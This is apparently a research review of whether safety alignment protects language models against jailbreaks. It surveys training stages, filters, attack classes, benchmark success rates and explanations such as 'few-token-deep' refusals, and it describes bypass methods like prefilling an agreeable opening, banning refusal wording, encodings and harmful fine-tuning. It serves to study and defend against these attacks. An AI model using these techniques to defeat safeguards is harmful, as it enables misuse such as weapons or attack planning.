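# Whether Safety Alignment Protects Models Against Jailbreaks, and What Public Catalogues of Attacks Do to That Protection

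## Jailbreaks, safety alignment and public catalogues of attacks

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a language model comply with a request that its safeguards should block. People have been writing and sharing jailbreaks since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the same period, developers have trained their models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them, some with far more effort than others. Whether that effort makes a model harder to jailbreak is an empirical question. Jailbreak techniques also circulate openly in forums, code repositories, research datasets and vulnerability databases, and whether this weakens the protection is an empirical question too.

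Some readers of such material are not hobbyists. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model is first trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. During this stage, called pretraining, it learns much of what the writing contains, including dangerous knowledge. It has not yet been trained to refuse, so it responds to a harmful question by continuing the text with words it predicts are likely to follow.

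Instruction tuning turns the predictor into an assistant. The developer trains it on requests paired with good answers, and if few of those answers are refusals, the model learns to answer more or less anything. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, put questions from 13 forbidden scenarios to Dolly, an early open model, and on average about 86% of the attempts succeeded with no jailbreak at all. (Some of the scenarios were mild, such as asking for a legal opinion.)

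Models learn to refuse mostly in a third stage of training. Developers collect several answers to the same request, have people or another model choose the better ones, and train the model to answer more like the ones chosen. When people choose, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a harmful request, the better answer is a refusal or a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous part. Red-teamers, who attack the model on purpose, supply difficult cases. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists both human feedback and red-teaming among the techniques that developers use for safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a similar process of pretraining followed by further training towards the values in a written constitution, with paid workers choosing between answers and probing for failures.

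Safety alignment is training that makes the model itself decline harmful requests. This training changes the model's parameters, so its effects are copied along with them. That matters for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a user who runs a private copy can leave out every external filter, and the developer cannot patch that copy.

Filters are separate from the model. An input filter screens the request before the model answers, and an output filter screens the answer before the user sees it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) also describes monitors that read the model's hidden reasoning or internal activations while it is composing an answer. Account monitoring is slower than any of these. The developer reviews stored conversations for patterns of misuse and can ban the people responsible. The word "safeguards" covers safety alignment,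 filters, monitoring and bans.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, which makes it unusually easy to separate the effect of safety alignment from that of external filters. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate classifiers monitor requests to Fable 5, and when they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. Vetted partners get Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on both versions for 30 days, partly to study new jailbreaks. Safety alignment is the same in both versions, so if one resists a cyber jailbreak better than the other, the filters account for the difference.

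Most comparisons do not isolate the effect of safety training. The developer of a well-guarded model has invested heavily in safeguards of every kind, while a minimally guarded model has little beyond basic refusal training. A tester who reaches both through their developers' ordinary interfaces measures all the safeguards together, so a large gap between the models could come from better training, better filters or both.

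### What counts as a jailbreak, and how researchers score one

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give a compact formal definition. The attacker starts with a harmful prompt *P* that the aligned model *M* would normally refuse, and applies a transformation *T* to get a disguised prompt *T*(*P*). The jailbreak succeeds if

Judge( *M*(*T*(*P*)), *P* ) = true,

that is, if a judge finds that the model's answer fulfils the intent of the original prompt. The judge never looks at the disguised version, since the disguise may have changed the wording past recognition. A harmful answer to some other question does not count.

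Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. If a tester sends 36 harmful requests using the same jailbreak and the judge finds 27 harmful answers, the attack success rate is 27/36, or 75%.

An attack's success rate is easy to calculate, but judging which responses count as successes is hard. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 examples. A judge that matched set phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while the best judge, a large language model with a tailored prompt, agreed about 91% of the time. Errors of ordinary size can change a result substantially. Timm and colleagues combined three automated scorers, checked them against human labels on 600 responses, and found that the combination missed 23.6% of the real successes and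 wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If a judge with those error rates counted 27 successes out of 36, the real number would be about 35.

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate applies only to one attack on one model. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 30 published attacks under identical conditions and found that success rates against GPT-5.1 alone ranged from 0% to 94%. The average was 29.5%, but almost none of the attacks had a rate close to that. The paper also warns against comparing rates from different papers, because the test questions, the target, the judge and the number of permitted tries all differ.

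A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, but definitions of "most" vary. Timm and colleagues require harmful answers to at least 75% of 72 requests (54) in at least one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber). Anthropic sets no percentage. Its launch post defines a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness that lets a user work with the model as if the safeguards were absent. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, requires a technique that keeps working across the many exchanges a harmful project would need, rather than one that produces a single toxic reply. A technique could meet the 75% threshold but not these stricter definitions.

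These definitions have already mattered in practice. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock requests that were probably harmless; narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour; and universal ones. The company classed the Amazon finding as minor.

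Attack success rate also does not measure how hard the attack was to find. To capture this, researchers estimate the cost to jailbreak, which is the money or expert time needed to find a working universal jailbreak. The robustness advantage is this cost for a well-guarded model divided by the cost for a minimally guarded one. A value of 1 would mean that the extra safeguards made the model no harder for a determined attacker to jailbreak.

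### The broad classes of attack

Taxonomies differ in detail, but most attacks in the surveys by Xu and colleagues and Chu and colleagues fall under a few headings:

- role-play and persuasion, which wrap the request in a story, a persona or a false claim of authority;
- obfuscation, which hides the wording behind an encoding, a rare language or small edits to the text;
- template mutation, which varies a complete prompt that already works;
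- multi-turn attacks, which approach the harmful request gradually over a conversation;
- model-written attacks, in which a second language model drafts and refines the prompts;
- optimisation, which searches for effective strings using the target's gradients or output probabilities;
- sampling attacks, which leave the request alone and change the settings by which the model picks its words.

These attacks can also be static or adaptive. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is one the attacker revises in response to the target's answers. An attack prompt written by a language model is still static if that model never receives the target's replies.

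Attackers also combine techniques. Timm and colleagues gathered 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources, and counted more than 100 million valid combinations. A list of a few dozen published ideas can therefore yield many more possible attacks than it contains.

### From shared prompts to vulnerability databases

The first public catalogues of jailbreaks were online discussions. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, users of the forum site Reddit and the chat platform Discord were posting role-play prompts, of which "Do Anything Now" became the best known. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 803 accounts between December 2022 and December 2023. Nearly four in five of those accounts posted only one. A forum thread typically contains the prompt, a tag and other users' comments on whether it worked, and anyone who finds the thread can read it. One Reddit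 group devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT drew 12,800 members in six months.

Prompt-sharing websites stored prompts in a searchable form, with titles, authors and dates. One of them, JailbreakChat, let users vote on which prompts worked. From September 2023, such sites supplied more than three quarters of the new jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues found. The sites were short-lived; JailbreakChat, for example, stopped updating after May 2023.

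Many papers reported an attack but withheld the prompts, so nobody could check the result or test a defence against it. To fix this, Chao and colleagues released JailbreakBench in 2024, an open repository of working attacks. Each record contains the harmful goal, the prompt, the model's response, the number of queries used and the judge's verdict. They expected defenders to train on the collection, and they note that Google's Gemini 1.5 team was among the early users of the benchmark. The repository also includes prompts from JailbreakChat, so part of that amateur catalogue remained available after its website closed.

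Later repositories store attacks as software. Fang and colleagues built a system of language-model agents that reads a paper describing an attack and writes a runnable version, in 28 minutes on average. It reproduced 30 attacks, eight of them from the paper's text alone, and the average success rate was within 0.3 percentage points of the published figures. They say the tool is meant for researchers and authorised red-teamers and is not a cookbook. But if agents can rebuild an attack from its description this quickly, withholding the code gives less protection than it used to.

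Vulnerability databases, a format borrowed from software security, publish the least about each attack. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme run by Mozilla, pays researchers for jailbreaks and addresses its public material to researchers, defenders, vendors and journalists. Each entry in its *Public Disclosures* gives a short description of the mechanism, a severity level and a score. The list showed 92 public entries and 790 hidden ones, which paying customers can read hundreds of days early. Under its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, 0DIN excludes techniques that work only on Grok, Mistral's models or Cohere's Command R, because it considers those three too willing to break content policies already. This exclusion affects comparisons between models based on the database.

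A shared reporting system is at an early stage. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduces FLARE-AI, a tool that prepares one report for all affected developers, security coordinators and incident databases. At launch, only a few organisations were receiving reports through it. Much of what people know about jailbreaks never reaches any public list. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic whose confidentiality agreements can indefinitely bar participants from disclosing what they find, and say that many jailbreakers post on the social network X instead.

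A reader can copy a prompt from any of these catalogues unchanged (verbatim reuse) or build a new prompt from the idea behind it (mechanism reuse). Timm and colleagues chose mechanism reuse for their tests because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts in wide circulation. If they are right, a test that replays old prompts will understate how much a catalogue helps an attacker who is willing to adapt them.

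### Dividing the question

"Do public jailbreaks defeat safety alignment?" combines several questions. The first is whether safety alignment, or the larger set of safeguards, makes a model harder to jailbreak at a given moment. Researchers can test this by running the same attacks on several models in the same week. The second is whether publishing attacks changes how much the safeguards help, which requires measurements from before and after publication. The third is whether publication affects well-guarded and minimally guarded models differently, which determines whether the well-guarded models' robustness advantage shrinks.

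A hypothetical example shows why a catalogue's effect on absolute risk needs separate treatment. Suppose finding a universal jailbreak costs $10,000 for a well-guarded model and $100 for a minimally guarded one, a 100-fold robustness advantage. A new catalogue then halves both costs, to $5,000 and $50. The advantage is still 100-fold, but more people can afford to attack either model, so the absolute risk has risen. Someone who looked only at the ratio would miss this harm, and someone who looked only at the $5,000 might conclude that the safeguards were failing.

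Publication need not change the two costs by the same proportion. The minimally guarded model may have been so easy to break that published techniques save an attacker almost nothing. If its cost falls only to $90 while the well-guarded model's falls to $2,000, the advantage drops to about 22. Alternatively, the developer of the well-guarded model may use the same catalogue to block the attacks in it, pushing the cost back up to $10,000, while nobody fixes the minimally guarded model and its cost stays at $50. Publication would then have doubled the advantage to 200.

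Absolute risk also depends on which other models are available, which no ratio captures. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker stopped by one model can try another. If a minimally guarded model is capable enough for the purpose, the attacker will use it, however large its competitor's advantage.

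## The case that safety alignment makes models harder to jailbreak

Supporters of this view think safety alignment can teach a model to respond to what attackers are requesting, however they phrase it, and not only to refuse blunt requests. Most disguises would then fail, and finding one that works would take more time or money. If this is right, extra safety training should lower the success rate of attacks, including kinds that never appeared in training, when nothing else about the model changes.

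### How training could block a disguised request

Adversarial training turns successful attacks into training examples. Red-teamers or an automated attacker run jailbreaks against the model and keep the ones that work. The developer pairs each of them with a refusal, adds ordinary requests with helpful answers, and trains the model on the mixture. The attackers then start again on the new version, and whatever still works goes into the next round. Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, also describe defences that change the quantity training minimises:

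total loss = task loss + λ × safety loss.

The task loss measures errors on ordinary work, the safety loss measures unsafe behavior, and λ sets the weight given to safety. If λ is too high, the model also refuses harmless requests.

Training a model on disguised requests should help against attacks the developer has never seen, if the training set contains many disguises and uses them for harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The model then can't use the disguise to decide whether to refuse, so it has to respond to the underlying request to get the answer right. If the training set contains few disguises, or disguises only harmful requests, the model may just learn to spot the disguises.

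Another method trains the model to reason about the developer's written safety rules before it answers. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) gives deliberative alignment as a prominent example. The model first writes out what the user wants, which rule is relevant, and whether that rule permits an answer. Without this step, the first few words of a model's reply largely determine whether it helps or refuses. Reasoning lets a model restate a disguised request in plain terms and correct a bad start.

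A third approach trains the model to detect misleading wording in a request. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) begin with an example unrelated to safety. When a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, a model may recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking, overlooking that the car has to get there too. Wang and colleagues argue that many jailbreaks exploit the same tendency to respond to the wording of a request without examining its purpose. They write *z*(*x*) for the meaning of a request *x*. A disguise *τ* changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so *z*(*τ*(*x*)) = *z*(*x*), and a vigilant model should respond to *τ*(*x*) much as it responds to *x*.

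To train this vigilance, they used posts from Ruozhiba, a Chinese online community, to make 72,000 examples of trick questions with false premises, wordplay and similar traps. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, is given a note explaining each trap. The model in training is given only the question and writes its own answer. Training moves its word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's.

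Their theory also says when the skill should carry over to jailbreaks. In a simplified linear picture of the model, let *D* be the average shift that a disguise causes in the model's internal representation of a request. Then

*D* ≤ *ρ* [ (cos *α* / *κ*) √(*E*/*μ*) + *L* sin *α* ].

Here *ρ* is the size of the change in wording, and *α* is the angle between that change and the kinds covered in training. *E* is the model's remaining error on trick questions, *κ* and *μ* measure how varied those questions were in wording and meaning, and *L* is the model's sensitivity to changes that training did not cover. When a disguise resembles the trick questions used in training, *α* is close to zero and a lower error guarantees a smaller shift, but when it resembles none of them, *α* is close to 90 degrees and training provides no guarantee. Wang and colleagues did not measure these quantities, so the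 formula cannot predict how often an attack will succeed.

### Comparisons between released models

Models from companies that invest more in alignment tend to resist published attacks better. An early example is *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to compare OpenAI's models from 2023 with small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1. Plain requests succeeded 9.7% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo and 40.0% of the time on the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. With jailbreaks written by people, the figures were 2.6% and 41.2%. The gap disappeared for one attack in which a language model searches for working prompts, which succeeded 57.7% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo and 52.8% on the DeepSeek model. Wu and colleagues report that OpenAI's interface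 added no moderation of its own, so filters probably do not explain GPT-4 Turbo's lead, though differences in size and general ability might.

Xu and colleagues covered a wider range of models, released from 2023 to 2025. They ran 13 published attacks on ten models with the same 200 HarmBench requests, the same low-randomness setting and the same judging procedure. The average success rates were:

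| Model | Year | Average success of the 13 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 2024 | 16.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 2025 | 23.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 2025 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Max (Alibaba) | 2025 | 35.1% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 2024 | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 2024 | 56.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 2023 | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 61.8% |
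| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 2023 | 61.9% |

Neither age nor size explains this ranking. Qwen3 235B is two years newer than Mistral 7B and more than thirty times larger, yet the attacks worked equally well on both. The top models were also nearly immune to some attacks that used to work almost every time. A template-mutation attack succeeded on 92.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but 1% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Other attacks still worked, including one that hides the request in an innocent-looking task, which succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% of requests to o1-mini.

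Xu and colleagues hypothesize that policy reasoning, heavy red-teaming and layered safeguards account for the improvement, but their comparison cannot separate the three. For instance, OpenAI trained o1-mini with deliberative alignment, but the model also has guardrails, so filters may have stopped some of the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash have guardrails too.

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, avoided hidden filters by running 32 open-weight models on their own machines. The models came from 13 families and had between 3 billion and 235 billion parameters. Each ran with its developer's recommended sampling settings and received the same roughly 22,000 prompts, drawn from five collections that together include 56 jailbreak techniques. One safety model judged every response nine times, and the majority verdict counted.

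The ranking uses each model's worst result across several further attacks. In the most effective of these, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, and some commercial services also allow it. Even by this harsh standard, the families differed widely. The most resistant models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, while the weakest families were the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, Mistral v0.3 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS. GPT-OSS and Seed-OSS both came out in August 2025, and Seed-OSS, with 36 billion parameters, is between the two GPT-OSS models in size.

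Li and colleagues found no general relationship between a model's size and its resistance to jailbreaks. In several families, including GPT-OSS and Llama, the larger models were easier to attack. The researchers interpret the differences between families as a sign of how much each developer had invested in safety. That is plausible, since the models were tested locally, where filters could not account for the differences, and size alone does not explain them. But the developers' training data and methods also differed in ways unrelated to safety, and comparisons between companies cannot hold those constant.

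### Comparisons that hold the model constant

A cleaner test takes one model and changes only its training. Wong and colleagues came close to this by comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had aligned, with Dolphin 2.9.1, a derivative of Llama 3 8B that they class as unaligned. They gave both models the same prompts, including jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had collected from public sources, and used the same judge to score the responses. Attacks succeeded 36% of the time on the aligned model and 60% on the unaligned one. In a second experiment, the figures were 38.5% and 52%. Some of the gap may come from other changes that Meta made between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

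Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, compared a better-matched pair of models. Both are versions of Zephyr, which derives from Mistral 7B. One had received only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The other was the same model after one more stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Machado and colleagues sent each model 520 harmful requests disguised with an encoding. The attack succeeded on 96% of requests to the fine-tuned model and 12% of requests to the preference-trained one. For another pair built on Mistral 7B, the rates were 85% and 8%.

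These gaps are very large, but they depend on a template in the prompt that tells the model how to begin its answer. Without the template, the encoding attack almost never worked on any of the four models. With the template, an attack that appends meaningless-looking strings succeeded 95% of the time on the fine-tuned Zephyr and 19% on the preference-trained one. Without it, the rates were 54% and 33%, so the advantage of preference training shrank from 76 percentage points to 21. (The strings also differed in length between the two models.) Machado and colleagues conclude that one success rate from one prompt format is a poor measure of a model's safety.

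All of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Li and colleagues compared a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already aligned, with a version that DeepSeek had trained further to imitate the reasoning of R1. They attacked both by adding misleading reasoning to the end of harmful prompts. On one collection of requests, the attacks' success rate rose from 7.9% for Meta's version to 58.6% for DeepSeek's. They conclude that DeepSeek's training damaged the model's safety alignment. If so, that alignment had been blocking a large share of attacks, although DeepSeek's training changed the model in other ways too.

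Xu and colleagues tested the opposite change by adding protection to finished models. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it heads towards harmful output, and repeated the 13 attacks. Averaged over the attacks, success fell by 71% on Mistral and 77% on Llama, relative to each model's original rates. On Llama, a cipher attack stopped working altogether, but one multi-turn attack's success rate fell by only a quarter. The models also became slightly less accurate on ordinary tasks.

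The largest gains come from a pipeline called SInternal, which Wang and colleagues applied to three open reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. SInternal first trains a model on examples of checking answers for safety, then uses reinforcement learning to reward safe answers and correct reasoning. Across three collections of jailbreaks, the average share of answers that a judge marked unsafe or controversial fell from 62.0% to 17.4%. The models refused about 4% of harmless requests both before and after training, so the pipeline did not work by making them refuse everything.

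If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, such a drop would raise the expected number of attempts an attacker needs from about 1.6 to 5.7. That would noticeably slow someone copying prompts by hand, but would make little difference to someone running a program. Real attempts are not independent, though. An attacker who learns from each refusal would need fewer, and a request that the model refuses reliably might take far more.

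The evidence on reasoning alone is less consistent. Some of the open models can answer with or without reasoning first, and Li and colleagues compared the two modes without changing the models' parameters. Reasoning helped when the attacker had written the start of the answer. The strongest attack of this kind succeeded on 35.2% of one set of requests to GPT-OSS-120B without full reasoning and on none with it. Against jailbreaks in the prompt, reasoning helped the GPT-OSS models, Seed-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air but made most of the Qwen3 models worse. On one collection, Qwen3 32B gave unsafe responses to 7.0% of prompts without reasoning and 21.9% with it. Part of that rise comes from harmful material in the reasoning, which Li and colleagues counted even when the model then refused, but the final answers alone were still unsafe 13.3% of the time. Thinking for longer does not by itself make a model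 safer, and what training has taught it to think about probably matters more.

### Requests and attacks that were not in training

Even if all these numbers are accurate, they may not show that the models are more robust. The tests mostly use published attacks, which developers can train on, so a model might do well because its training included the same attacks.

Wu and colleagues' results give some support to this suspicion. Between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate of human-written jailbreaks fell from 24.7% to 3.1%, but that of plain harmful requests rose from 22.2% to 33.8%. Better recognition of harm should have lowered both. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI trained the newer version against jailbreak prompts then in circulation.

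Xu and colleagues examined the objection directly. They fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on HarmBench itself, to see whether exposure to the test would make them as resistant as newer models. They also built a second set of harmful requests with minimal overlap with HarmBench. These are the averages over the 13 attacks:

| Models | Success on HarmBench | Success on the new requests |
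|---|---|---|
| Older models, original | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| Older models, fine-tuned on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8% | 22.8% |

Fine-tuning the old models on HarmBench reproduced 28 of the 40 percentage points that separated them from the new ones. Exposure could therefore explain much of the newer models' advantage, but Xu and colleagues conclude that it cannot explain all of it. The fine-tuned models also improved almost as much on requests they had never seen, which supports the case for alignment because it means they had learned something more general than which specific requests to refuse.

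But the new requests used the same 13 attacks, so a model trained on those attack types would have done well on both sets. To find out whether protection extends to new kinds of attack, researchers need to control what goes into training.

Besides testing SInternal, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same three models on a simple safety set of 5,000 examples with no jailbreaks, half of them plainly harmful requests and half sensitive but harmless ones. Jailbreak success still fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and test and stayed level in the ninth, with an average drop of 8.7 percentage points. The models' original developers may have trained them on jailbreaks earlier, but any such training came before both measurements, so it cannot explain the drop.

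Training on the trick questions first lowered the jailbreak success rate by another 12.0 points on average, and the rate fell in all nine combinations. For Qwen3 8B on one jailbreak collection, the rate was 77% for the released model, 65% after the simple safety training and 41% after both stages. About 1% of the trick questions concerned safety, and Wang and colleagues did not repeat the experiment without them. They also ran each training set-up only once per model, so the smaller differences may be noise. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 4–5% in the released models to 8–9% after both stages.

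The models' written reasoning suggests how the trick questions helped. Models trained on them were 14 to 16 points more likely to let a safety rule decide the response before they began planning a harmful answer. Models without that training often understood the real request and went ahead anyway. Wang and colleagues had expected the trick questions to help models see through the disguise, but models worked out the real request about equally often with and without them.

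*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a test that leaves whole families of attack out of training. Unlike ordinary alignment training, its method learns which attention heads (the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on) to strengthen or weaken. When trained only on plain harmful requests, the protected model rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks. Adding human-written jailbreaks and machine-optimised strings to the training set raised this only to 96.6%. Training only on human-written jailbreaks gave 98.3%, and training only on optimised strings gave 97.2%. The over-refusal rate was between 10% and 11.5% in all four versions.

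## The case that safety alignment teaches refusal but not robustness

Critics of safety alignment mostly accept that it lowers attack success rates, but doubt that it does much to stop a determined attacker. They argue that training teaches a model to refuse requests that resemble its training examples, and that much of that refusal depends on the first few words of the answer. An attacker who words the request unusually, or gets the model to start its answer without refusing, meets little resistance, even if the model refuses every plain request.

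### Two ways for safety training to fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) explains how competing objectives make jailbreaks possible. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. These objectives are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. Many later papers build on this explanation.

In one attack of this kind, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. After that phrase, a refusal is very unlikely, and the model answers the harmful request. When Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with a simple greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. In another attack, the prompt forbids the usual wording of refusals. When they reversed these rules to encourage apologies,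 the attack failed on every request.

The second failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model learns to follow instructions written in encodings, rare languages and odd formats, but its safety training probably included few harmful requests in those forms. The model therefore answers such a request as it would any other.

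Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They tested 32 harmful requests from the two developers' own red-teaming, which had informed safety training, and 317 more that they had GPT-4 generate. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the red-teaming. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, regardless of quality. Both models are now very old, but the explanation implies that larger models should not automatically be safer, because the conflict between objectives remains and pretraining gives them more abilities for safety training to cover. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Policy reasoning is arguably an attempt at this, since the model uses its own abilities to decide whether to answer.

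Mismatched generalisation also suggests that combining attacks should make them more effective. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether techniques that a model blocks individually can succeed together because the combination is unlike anything in safety training. It reports evidence that they can. If this holds widely, a model whose developer has patched every known technique may still be vulnerable to combinations of them.

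### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that a model can look safe if training changes only how its answers begin. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The researchers then gave the base version, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal to continue from. Its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

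The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* shows why this is risky. Write *h*₁ for the first token (a word or piece of a word) and *h*₊ for the rest:

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(*h*₊ | *x*, *h*₁).

The probability of a harmful response is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring this product close to zero by reducing only the first probability. If the second stays near 1, an attacker who can supply the first token will almost certainly get the rest of the response.

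Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base models token by token on harmful answers and found that the two differed greatly over the first few tokens but much less after that. When they started Llama 2 7B Chat's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42% of the time. With the first 40 tokens, it did so 57% of the time.

They argue that several other attacks exploit the same weakness. Optimisation attacks usually search for a string that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing, and sampling attacks repeat the request under different settings until an answer doesn't start with a refusal. Fine-tuning, which anyone with the model's parameters can do, has its largest effect on the first few tokens of an answer. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

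Part of the cause is that people rarely write training examples in which an assistant starts to help with a crime and then stops. Reinforcement learning does not make up for this, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces harmful text that could be penalised.

Two later papers look for a cause in the training process. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that early tokens get a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points instead to how readily a base model completes a refusal after the first few words. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives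 that token. This factor is 0.95 when *p* = 0.05 and 0.01 when *p* = 0.99. Training therefore changes the start of the refusal and leaves the rest nearly as it was.

Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for the start of training, assuming that *p* approaches 1 as the answer goes on. But when they measured *p* in two Llama models, it levelled off at around 0.5. The push would then be about half its maximum, still a substantial signal. Their mechanism probably explains some of the concentration on early tokens, but not all.

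In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described the alignment of current models as shallow in this sense. But the measurements above come from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also cautions that such evidence covers selected models and settings, and does not establish that safety as a whole is just a filter added on top.

### Many routes to the same failure

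If all jailbreaks exploited one internal weakness, developers might be able to stop them all with one repair. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for such a weakness in five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 attack methods and used them to train probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. The probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed from the model's state after it had processed the prompt but before it answered.

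The probes worked well on attack types they had been trained on. Their accuracy was above 80% for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than chance. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, on which the probes transferred better.

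Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features, but their probes may have learned the style of each attack instead of the reason it worked. At least some of the features affect behaviour, because altering the models' internal states in the direction a probe indicated changed how often the models complied, and in the most effective cases nearly doubled the success rate.

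Other researchers have found that refusal depends on very few components. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work that traces safety alignment in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and a study in which changing a single neuron bypassed it. These results are compatible with Kirch and colleagues', since many kinds of prompt could disable the same few components in different ways. This might also explain why AttentionSwitch, which strengthens or weakens attention heads directly, blocked most attacks after training only on plain harmful requests. Ordinary safety training doesn't control attention heads directly, so a model that has learned to resist one type of attack may stay vulnerable to another.

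### A theorem about long prompts

Some critics go further and argue that no amount of training can remove jailbreaks, often citing a theorem by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. The theorem treats a model's output distribution *P* as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

*P* = *α* *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) *P*₊.

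The weight *α* is the bad component's share before anyone enters a prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). Wolf and colleagues make two main assumptions. First, the bad component's average score never rises above some negative number *γ*, whatever the prompt. Second, each sentence drawn from the bad component supplies, on average, more than *β* units of evidence that it came from there and not from the good component. Then, for any *α* above zero and any small *ε*, some prompt of about

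(1/*β*) × [ ln(1/*α*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4 ]

sentences pushes the whole model's average score below *γ* + *ε*.

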